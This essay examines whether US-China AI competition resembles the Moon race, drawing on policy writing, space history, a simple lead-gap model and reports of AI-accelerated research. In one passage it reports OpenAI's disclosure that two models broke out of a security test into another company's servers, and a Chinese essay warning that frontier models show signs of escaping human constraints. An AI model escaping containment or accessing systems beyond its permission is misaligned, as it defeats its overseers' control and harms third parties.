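# Does the US-China AI race have a finish line? The case against the space-race comparison

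## What does "no finish line" mean, and who says it?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and American politicians usually describe their rivalry as a race. Many compare it with the space race, the Cold War contest with the Soviet Union that the United States won, in the usual telling, by landing astronauts on the Moon in 1969. The comparison implies that the country should pursue AI as hard as it pursued the Moon. Critics, including one who helped write the US government's AI strategy, answer that competition in AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing to end it, so "winning" has no clear meaning.

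That strategy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, a 28-page document listing more than 90 federal actions, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". In its introduction, several senior officials describe a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They write that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Critics keep returning to the sentence that says America and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race". The Hill reported that month that outside observers mostly agreed and drew the same parallels with the space race and the arms race. The introduction contains no test for when the race is over. The closest thing to one is the size of a country's AI ecosystem, but a country can have the largest one this year and lose that lead the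 next.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fear of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's State Council published a "New Generation AI Development Plan", which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that ranked the new technological contest alongside or above the space race. Transformer argues more broadly that technology companies pushed the race story because it helped them win contracts and fend off regulation. That may be so, but the story could still be true.

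The Biden and Trump administrations both told the country to win the AI race, but they had different ideas of what winning meant. Under President Biden, senior officials came to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Some believed that whichever country got there first would dominate permanently. Several of President Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was close. For David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, winning meant having the world run on American chips, software and standards.

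### The argument in steps

The critics' case runs roughly like this:

1. A race that someone can win needs a goal that the contestants share, an end that all of them would recognise, and a result that lasts.
2. The Moon landing supplied these. The goal was to put people on the Moon, the whole world could see who had done it, and nobody else can ever be first.
3. Competition in AI does not supply them.
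4. So "win the race" cannot guide policy, because no state of affairs would count as having won.

A finish line is a point, recognisable by all sides, at which a contest is over and its result can no longer be reversed. The usual candidates in AI fit this definition poorly. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the frontier moves with every release and nobody reaches it for good. AGI seems more like a fixed point, but people disagree about how much "nearly all intellectual work" covers. In August 2026 the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* described the leading laboratories as turning from AGI towards superintelligence as their strategic focus. If laboratories change targets before anyone has agreed that they reached AGI, then AGI is a poor finish line.

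Step 4 is the weak one. Firms in competitive industries have no finish line either, and "stay ahead of the competition" guides them reasonably well. To get from "there is no end" to "the slogan is useless", a critic needs another premise, such as that a temporary lead is worth less than the slogan implies, or that people who believe in a finish line will take risks they would otherwise refuse. Some critics argue for such a premise, but others leave it out.

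### No endpoint

People who say that the AI race has no finish line may mean that the competition has no endpoint, that it is many contests with different leaders, or that the two countries have different goals. Critics switch between these claims, sometimes within a page. The claims rest on different evidence, and one can be false even if the others are true.

Two American law professors, Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama and Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, give the fullest defence of the no-endpoint claim in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in May 2026 on the law and security site Lawfare. They allow that the metaphor may have suited the space race, with its "flag-on-the-Moon moment", but see no equivalent in AI. They describe military AI as a growing stock of dangerous capabilities and say that whatever one great power invents, the other soon has as well.

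Arbel and Tokson then consider what a lasting victory would take. The United States could conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watch forever so that nobody rebuilt it, or threaten annihilation so credibly that China accepted permanent subordination. They argue that officials who have any of this in mind when they talk about winning owe the public an open debate about it.

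Arbel and Tokson make the claim conditional, writing that "short of preemptive conquest of a peaceful competitor, there is no finish line". Someone who thinks superintelligence would make subjugation quick and easy can accept that sentence and still believe in a finish line. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors, would give one country a lasting lead. Their conclusion depends on that doubt more than their headline suggests.

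The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes AI development as a continuous process with "no single threshold that confers omnipotence". Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the word "race" unsatisfactory throughout 2025 because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. He recommends the writer Dan Wang's 2025 annual letter as a better treatment.

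The most surprising name on the list is Dean Ball, who was senior policy adviser for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the plan's primary staff drafter. In *The Bitter Lessons*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball calls "race" an "especially inapt metaphor". He argues that the space race made sense to people because its objective was clear, whereas nobody, including OpenAI and both governments, can answer the question "the AI race to where?" He prefers the image of two ships on the open sea, each heading for a destination its crew can barely imagine. He writes that the accurate description would be an "unbounded, multi-dimensional, technological, scientific, and economic competition".

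Ball does not love the plan's title, "Winning the Race". He says the drafters had many reasons for it, and the one he gives is that the accurate phrase is awkward to say and would hardly fit on a title page. He is confident that the relevant people in the administration understand the subtleties.

People who use the race metaphor may privately discount it, but it can still shape public arguments. Arbel and Tokson collect examples, such as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's remark that military AI will be a race and that therefore "speed wins". That conclusion follows only if military AI actually resembles a race.

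People who deny that there is a finish line can still take the competition seriously. Ball, for example, thinks that arriving before China is probably worth something, supports the American strategy, and sees the two countries as stuck in a structural conflict.

### Many contests

Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence who is now at Stanford, came at the subject from another side. In July 2025, the month of the Action Plan, he and Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND published "The Real AI Race" in the journal Foreign Affairs. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, their own summary of the article, call the picture of a sprint to AGI "dangerously incomplete" and count at least five races:

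- to innovate, which is the race for AGI
- to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies
- to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption
- to build the data centres, chips and standards that the rest of the world uses
- to the bottom on safety, which both countries should try not to run

They gave the United States a narrow lead in the first and thought its position in the other four far more precarious.

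The AI race can still contain finish lines, just as each race at an athletics meeting has one. Kahl and Mitre still write about winning, and they list what the government should do in each event. They also quote Sacks, who gave the only measurable definition of victory that an official has offered: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." Reaching 80 percent still wouldn't end the race, because customers could later drop American technology and the government would have to defend its lead.

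By January 2026, six months after describing five races for the United States to run, Kahl had changed his view. Writing alone in Foreign Affairs, he disputes the premise of "a single finish line and a single victor" in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He argues that the competition is splitting into separate domains: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries use, and the integration of AI into robots, vehicles, factories and weapons. The United States leads clearly in computing, where by his figures its firms control about 70 percent of the world's capacity and Chinese companies roughly 10 percent. Its lead in models is narrower than it once looked, and China may well pull ahead in cheap exports and physical machines. President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to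 China made a split outcome even more likely. Kahl expects the United States will have to live with an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different areas and there is no clear winner.

The obvious reply is that one contest might decide the others. If AI far more capable than any human engineer arrives, it could also design the robots and run the factories, so winning the race to innovate could mean winning the rest. Kahl answers that an edge in one area does not automatically become an advantage in another. That is true of the AI of January 2026, but the two sides dispute whether it would be true of superintelligence, and counting the domains in which the countries compete does not settle that dispute.

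### Different goals

Ball's second complaint about the metaphor is that it implies both countries understand the destination in the same way. The American approach, he writes, is a bet that very advanced AI is near and hugely consequential, and that computing power is the main thing needed to get there. China did not strike him as "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and matters enormously. He saw three parts to China's strategy: robots and other AI-enabled hardware, fast imitation of American models (mostly through models that anyone can download), and putting today's AI to work in businesses and factories.

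Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a House committee much the same account in April 2026. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal and want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries at once. Spending plans and official documents are consistent with this. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. As Transformer points out, China's "AI+" initiative, the main blueprint for its national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has only a cautious line about exploring "development paths" to general AI. Beijing had also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would need to do.

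All of this described the spring of 2026 fairly well, but the evidence from Chinese laboratories has since moved quickly in the other direction. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with the American company Anthropic in self-improving AI. In September, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (CNA, 2026) covered "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology giants. The journalist Derek Thompson spent two weeks that month questioning a dozen specialists, and concludes in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that the old certainty about China is weakening. He points to a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May, in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, showed that he was devoted to building AGI. *China's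 self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reported that by November Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, was calling recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI.

Stating an ambition is easy, but Chinese laboratories are still short of chips and capital. "AGI" may also mean different things in the two countries. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI developing slowly through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans picture a sudden explosion in software.

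Laboratories do not speak for the state. The most striking document from the official side is an essay published on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges face global AI governance?";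 求是网, 2026), which suggests it was deliberate. In July, the same site had published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言 [Zhong Yan], 2026), which said that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. It was written after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into another company's servers.

The Qiushi essay reveals little about China's aims. Qing Yuan treats the intelligence explosion as a danger and never as a prize, and proposes international rules, cooperation that starts with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, and AI that always stays under human control. The essay sets no AGI goal and does not call for slowing down. Some readers also take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. It does weaken the assumption that the Party's thinkers dismiss runaway AI as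 a Silicon Valley fantasy. But people who fear a technology may still build it, as several American laboratories do.

On the evidence of late 2026, the different-goals claim still holds for China's published national plans, but not for several of its leading laboratories. It could stop being true altogether, and American policy could contribute to that. Ball worries that when prominent Americans announce that they will use AGI to build a permanent American-led order, frightened rivals may decide that they need AGI too. He writes that if China came to share the goal, the world would be "a much more dangerous place".

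The AI race would lack a finish line even if Beijing declared tomorrow that it meant to build AGI before the United States. The two countries would then share a goal, which is one of the three things a race needs. But they would have no agreed way of telling when either had reached it, and the loser might still get there a few months later and carry on. As Qing Yuan points out, people who try to govern AI face a constantly moving target because the technology's capabilities keep leaping ahead. An argument against the race comparison that rests entirely on China's lack of interest in AGI is therefore weaker, since a single speech in Beijing could refute it.

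There could also be a finish line even if China had never been racing towards it. This would be the case if the first country to build superintelligence could lock in its position for good. Whether it could depends on how long a lead in AI lasts and what the leader could do to its rival in the meantime, not on China's intentions.

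## Did the space race itself have a finish line?

The space race began without a destination. The United States picked the Moon three and a half years later because it was losing. Yet critics of the race comparison and the officials they criticise mostly agree on a simpler history, in which the United States won the space race by landing on the Moon and the race ended there.

### How the Moon became the goal

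The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. On 12 April 1961 it sent Yuri Gagarin, the first human in space, into orbit. Later that month, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs put further pressure on the new president, John F. Kennedy. Alan Shepard became the first American in space on 5 May, but NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* notes that his flight was short and only suborbital.

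According to the space historian John Logsdon, Kennedy took office hoping to work with the Soviets in space, but changed his mind when he saw the world applaud Gagarin. In *Memorandum for Vice President*, dated 20 April, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the Moon, an uncrewed landing, or a crewed trip there and back. He also asked about any other programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

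Eight days later Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, named a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the earliest dramatic project in which the Americans could come first. The next day the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, gave odds on each of Kennedy's options.

| Goal | American chance of being first | Dates von Braun expected |
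|---|---|---|
| Crewed laboratory in orbit | Not good | Soviets possibly in 1961, Americans in 1964 |
| Radio transmitter soft-landed on the Moon | "Sporting" | Soviets at any time, Americans in early 1962 |
| Crew sent around the Moon | "Sporting" | Soviets in 1962 or 1963 with one man, Americans in 1965 or 1966 with three |
| Crew landed on the Moon and brought back | "Excellent" | Americans in 1967 or 1968, with a crash programme |

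The Soviets could attempt the first three with a rocket they already had. Landing people and bringing them home needed a rocket about ten times as powerful, and von Braun thought the Soviets probably didn't have one either. He was not a neutral adviser, because he ran the NASA centre developing America's big rockets and recommended building more of them. But his reasoning has held up. American Spacecraft's *An Assessment of the Decision*, an online copy of part of a NASA history, also says that a landing was so far beyond both countries in 1961 that the Soviet lead would not decide the outcome.

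The United States was behind when it chose the finish line, and it chose one far enough away to leave time to catch up. If Kennedy had chosen the space laboratory instead, he would probably have lost. A country that is ahead has less reason to propose a new goal. In AI, that would make China more likely to want a different contest. Its emphasis on robots and factories looks a little like that, although Beijing has not declared a finish line there.

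On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. He requested $531 million for the first year and estimated that his space proposals together would need another $7 billion to $9 billion over the following five years. He also admitted that he could not guarantee the United States would be first.

The announcement changed the contest long before anyone built the rocket. In Logsdon's view, which the NASA history quotes, the United States undercut the Soviet spectaculars "without doing much except announcing its intention to join the contest". The Soviets continued to achieve firsts. The Diplomat's *The AI Race*, which compares the Soviet and American programmes with China's AI effort, lists Valentina Tereshkova's 1963 flight, the first by a woman, and Alexei Leonov's 1965 spacewalk. Both were real achievements,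 but by then a Moon landing was the bigger goal.

Kennedy came close to calling the race off. By September 1963 he was worried that the cost of the Apollo Moon programme would hurt his re-election, Logsdon told CBS News for *Apollo 11* in 2019. That month he suggested at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave an ambiguous response, and Kennedy died two months later. Logsdon believes Kennedy would have cooperated if the Soviets had been willing and pressed on alone if not. A joint expedition would have used much the same technology to reach the same Moon, but nobody would have won, so the Moon was a finish line only as long as the two governments treated it as one.

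### What happened at the line

The Soviets did compete to reach the Moon, though not very effectively. Logsdon describes a lunar programme that lacked money and central leadership, was full of personal rivalries, and was weakened further when its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died during surgery in 1966. Even so, the Soviets planned to send cosmonauts around the Moon before the American crew of Apollo 8, and the Kremlin stopped the plan only at the last minute, at the end of 1968. The giant N1 rocket, the Soviet counterpart to the American Saturn V, failed in both its test launches before Apollo 11 and in two more by 1972.

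Some 600 million people watched Neil Armstrong step onto the Moon on 20 July 1969. The Soviet Union had already begun to shift its attention to long flights and orbital stations. Von Braun had given the Americans poor odds of launching the first space station, and the Soviet Union did so in 1971 with Salyut 1, though few people remember that as winning the space race.

The Americans cut spending too. NASA took about 4.4 percent of the federal budget in 1966, according to CBS News. The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts the average since the 1970s at 0.71 percent and the share in 2026 at 0.36 percent. Winning the race doesn't quite explain the decline. Apollo's spending peaked three years before the landing, as The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* shows, largely because engineers spend the most while they are still designing and building. Political support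 was also already in doubt. In 1965 NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, said he doubted the nation would ever make another such commitment, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*.

The United States' actions after the landing are better evidence. Reason's *Why Did We Go to the Moon?* recounts that within little more than a year, NASA announced it would add no more landings to the remaining schedule. Apollo 18, 19 and 20 never flew. After six landings, NASA stated in its 1973 budget proposal that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and asked for nothing further. The last Apollo spacecraft flew in 1975, when it docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz. That mission used hardware left over from the race for a small version of the cooperation Kennedy had proposed twelve years earlier.

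### An endpoint inside a longer rivalry

There is a good case that the Moon landing was a true endpoint. It was public and irreversible, as the critics say. It was also checkable, and the Soviet government did not dispute it despite having a strong motive to expose a fake. Logsdon, who has studied the subject for decades, has no doubt that there was a race and that the United States won it.

The argument against a finish line is that the Cold War continued after the Moon landing. The two countries kept building missiles and spy satellites and competing for prestige. Logsdon himself writes that the landing's immediate impact soon faded, though it left lasting admiration for the United States. In July 2025, the week the Action Plan came out, Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* argued that victories in such races "haven't lasted long or meant much". The United States built the atomic bomb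 ahead of Germany, but Germany surrendered before anyone used it, and a decades-long nuclear stalemate with the Soviet Union followed. Axios calls the space race "similarly inconclusive" because the Soviets reached space first, the Americans reached the Moon first, and both then retreated from further human exploration for decades.

That last observation counts against Axios' own argument. If both sides stopped once somebody had won, the space race had an end. The arms race is a better example of a race without one, because neither side could safely stop.

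A public, checkable and irreversible achievement was also not enough to end the space race. Gagarin's flight in April 1961 was all three, and the Soviet Union could reasonably have declared victory then because nobody else could ever be the first human in space. The race continued because the Americans named a harder goal and the Soviets accepted it. It stopped in 1969 because the Soviets did not respond with a harder goal, such as Mars, that the Americans felt they had to match.

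The Moon race could end like this because the main prize was being first. Kennedy wanted to show the world that the United States was still the leading technological power, and his advisers described prestige as part of the Cold War battle. A Soviet landing in 1972 would have earned little of that prestige, so the Soviets had good reason to give up. The critics' contrast between space and AI holds, but more narrowly than they usually claim. The Moon landing ended a contest for prestige within a larger rivalry that had no finish line, and AI competition may be more like the larger rivalry.

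### The same argument about space

In January 2019 China landed its Chang'e-4 spacecraft on the far side of the Moon, and a Washington Post opinion piece declared that the United States was badly losing a new space race. *There is no space race*, Logsdon's reply in the magazine Aerospace America, made almost exactly the argument that critics now make about AI. He wrote that the 1960s contest had been a real race to a defined goal, whereas the United States and China were in an open-ended competition that both could lead: "There is no finish line in this competition." He objected to the word "race" partly because it understated the stakes, since a country that wins a race has little incentive to keep running.

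Later that year, The Space Review's *The myth of the “new space race”* made a similar case. Neither country was hurrying, and China spent less than a quarter as much on space as the United States. It argued that a real race would begin only if China made substantial progress towards mining asteroids, settling the Moon or beaming solar power to Earth commercially, because the two countries would then be competing for resources as well as prestige.

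By 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was saying that the United States was "very much in a space race right now". *US in renewed Moon race with China, timeline now measured in months* (IANS, 2026) reports an interview in which he said that China will certainly land astronauts on the Moon and that the question is whether Americans will return first. Americans already made the first landing in 1969, so the finish line he has set is the next crewed landing.

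Both countries have target dates for landing astronauts on the moon. China plans four missions, according to *China lays out plans to land astronauts on the moon 'before 2030'* (Wall, 2026): a test of its new crew capsule in Earth orbit in 2027, an uncrewed landing in 2028, a full rehearsal without a crew in 2029, and then a landing with astronauts. Officials usually give the deadline as "before 2030", though one account of a leaked slide puts it at the end of 2030. On 24 November 2026, China's space agency said the programme was advancing steadily, with launch-site exercises for a new rocket and the capsule due soon, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026).

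NASA flew astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026. It plans docking tests in Earth orbit in 2027 and a landing in 2028, and has not yet chosen between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. Both countries are behind schedule on robotic missions. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reported in October that China had postponed its Chang'e-7 lander until at least 2027, and that none of the four robotic landers NASA had hoped would launch in 2026 had done so.

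The United States is also not funding Artemis as if it were in a race. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo's funding peaked at roughly $42 billion a year in today's money, while Artemis has averaged about $6 billion. About a fifth of NASA's staff left in 2025, and the agency missed the previous declared finish line, a landing by 2024. A president can set a goal as clear as Kennedy's, but that is not enough to create a race like the one in the 1960s.

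The new Moon race also may not end when a country wins it. Isaacman wants a permanent outpost and promises that it "will not be a repeat of flags and footprints", according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026). When China delayed Chang'e-7, he said America might have "dodged a bullet", because the lander could have denied others access to some of the most interesting sites near the lunar south pole. Whichever country lands first, the other will still want a good site and a base.

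### Could AI have a Moon landing?

Logsdon was right about space in 2019, but within seven years the head of NASA had set a finish line. The same could happen in AI. The claim that the AI race has no finish line is partly based on what governments have announced so far, which could change. The useful question is whether any AI milestone they might choose would be as public, checkable and final as the Moon landing.

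Public knowledge of a breakthrough would be harder to guarantee in AI than in the space race. Von Braun could tell Johnson that the Americans would see the Soviets developing a way to refuel rockets in orbit, but a laboratory could train a superintelligent system inside a data centre and tell nobody for months.

It would also be hard to check whether a country had reached AGI, because people disagree about what counts, though this problem may be solvable. In *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Max Scott contrasts the "closure and public validation" of space milestones with AGI, which he expects people to recognise only gradually. But Washington and Beijing could in principle agree on a list of tasks and a panel of judges, and count any system that passed as AGI. That definition would be arbitrary, but so was Kennedy's deadline of landing on the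 Moon by the end of the decade.

It is much harder to set an AI milestone that would end the race. Suppose a government announced that the winner would be the first country whose AI designed a successful new drug with no human scientist involved. Everyone could see the result, experts could check it, and nobody else could ever be first. The loser would still keep developing AI, because it wanted the drugs, weapons and economic growth more than the record. Coming second to the Moon brought a country little benefit, but a country that comes second to AGI can still use it. For an AI milestone to be final, the winner would have to be able to stop the loser from following. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, believe superintelligence would make this possible.

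## Would a decisive strategic advantage be a finish line?

The best reply to critics of the race comparison is that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could end the whole rivalry, not just one contest within it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other advantages great enough "to achieve complete world domination". A country could have that ability, leave it unused and lose it again. The race would end only if the leader used its advantage or its rivals gave in to the threat.

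Two essays from 2024 based advice for the United States on this idea. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give its owner a "decisive economic and military advantage". He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI could then matter as much as the American-led coalition's 20-to-30-year technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

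Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something gentler in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wants a coalition of democracies, an "entente", to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting this offer than competing. Amodei hopes that democracies could make a temporary lead durable and create an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

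Anyone who recommends racing for such an advantage relies on several claims at once. Writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, an author who signs as Mateusz (2025), in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, separates four of them:

- **Possibility:** AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- **Desirability:** it would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to get that advantage first.
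- **Feasibility:** the United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment.
- **Racing:** an all-out effort is still America's best bet after rivals have reacted to it.

Most critics of racing attack the last claim, for instance by warning that an American crash programme would provoke a Chinese one. They may be right, but a race can be unwise to enter and still have a finish line. Whether this one does depends on whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible and feasible, and Mateusz mainly doubts that it is feasible.

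### A gap between two runners

A decisive strategic advantage is a gap between rivals, so how close the leader is to having one depends on the follower's progress as well as its own. In the space race, Soviet progress didn't change how far the Americans had to go to reach the Moon.

A simple model shows how such a gap behaves. Let c(t) be the leader's capability at time t, and suppose that the follower takes exactly the same path L months later. The gap between them is

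c(t) − c(t − L)

If the follower is L months behind, the gap equals L times the leader's average speed over the past L months, or roughly L times its current speed if that speed has been steady. The same time lag can therefore mean a much larger gap when progress is fast than when it is slow.

In an example with invented numbers, the follower is six months behind and each side normally gains 1 unit a month, so the gap starts at 6 units. In month 0 the leader reaches 100 units, the threshold at which AI takes over enough of the research to speed it up. The leader then gains 10 units a month for six months, runs out of easy improvements and returns to 1 unit a month. The follower does the same six months later.

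| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 6 |
| 3 | 130 | 97 | 33 |
| 6 | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| 9 | 163 | 130 | 33 |
| 12 | 166 | 160 | 6 |

The follower is six months behind in every row, yet the gap grows tenfold and then shrinks back. The lead is decisive only if a gap of about 60 units is enough to overpower the follower and the leader acts before it closes. After month 12 the race looks much as it did at the start, except that both countries have far more powerful AI.

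The size of the opportunity depends on the assumptions. With a lag of three months, the gap never exceeds 30 units. If the leader keeps gaining 10 units a month indefinitely, the gap stays at 60 even after the follower speeds up. The model also assumes that the follower can copy the leader's whole path, which it might not be able to do with far fewer chips.

Aschenbrenner's figures fit the formula. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary military progress, the size of the gap in the Gulf War. A lead of six months would equal only five years, and three months only two and a half. Aschenbrenner does say that "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves very rapidly, but a six-month lead would need a fortyfold speed-up to match even the low end of the Gulf War gap. Without that speed-up, the leader would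 need a weapon that works as soon as it is invented. Aschenbrenner's main candidate is superhuman hacking that shuts down the other side's armed forces.

### How long is the lag?

Recent estimates put the gap in months. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put downloadable models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which may matter more for a contest that hacking could decide.

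Both estimates compare publicly available models. American laboratories also have unreleased models, so China could be further behind the true frontier than estimated, although Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too. Benchmark scores may also overstate how capable a follower's models are if they were trained heavily for the benchmarks.

A case from 2024 shows why followers can catch up so fast. That September, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, so they no longer had to guess which of many ideas to pursue. Arbel and Tokson recount that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later.

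Arbel and Tokson list other ways a leader's knowledge reaches its rivals. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In the model above, all of this shortens L, and a leader that speeds up may even speed up its rival.

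This argument is strong for AI that companies sell and weaker for AI that they keep to themselves. Distilling a model requires access to its answers, and a laboratory on the verge of superintelligence might use its best system only for its own research. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where much of the knowledge lies in factories and workers' skills, but they expect spies to get round secrecy in AI. Aschenbrenner also thinks China could easily steal the key algorithms, or the finished model itself, unless American laboratories become much more secure. A stolen model would cut the lag to almost nothing, perhaps just when the lead mattered most.

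### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The formula's other quantity is speed, and the best evidence on it comes from inside Anthropic. Staff of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

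The estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows things its rivals don't, and that secrecy can protect some of its lead.

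METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more of it, and some of the acceleration then comes from the extra computing power. If he is right, a follower that obtained the same AI researchers would still need the extra computing power to get the same speed-up.

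Google DeepMind has given a different picture of its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the research. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He seems to have used the term fairly broadly, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI can help with all of those jobs without greatly speeding up the whole process if people remain the bottleneck elsewhere.

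METR's finding deserves more weight than either Google statement because outsiders produced it from internal data. But it covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. It also falls far short of showing a decisive lead. In the example, doubling the leader's speed for six months would widen the gap from 6 units to 12.

Whether the acceleration continues matters more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if it compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent this. They point out that each step in a model's performance has tended to need several times as much computing power as the last, and that progress will eventually run into limits on hardware and electricity. But according to Lorica,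 METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Diminishing returns may therefore arrive too late to keep the gap small.

Arbel and Tokson also claim that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves, unless self-improvement brings exponential returns. The model supports only part of this claim. The gap stops growing when the follower starts to accelerate, but it closes only after the leader slows down. Exponential growth would be worse for the follower, because the gap in capability would keep widening even if the lag stayed at six months. But the follower would still reach each of the leader's capabilities six months later. If those included a way to retaliate, the leader would still have only a short time to act.

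### Using the lead in time

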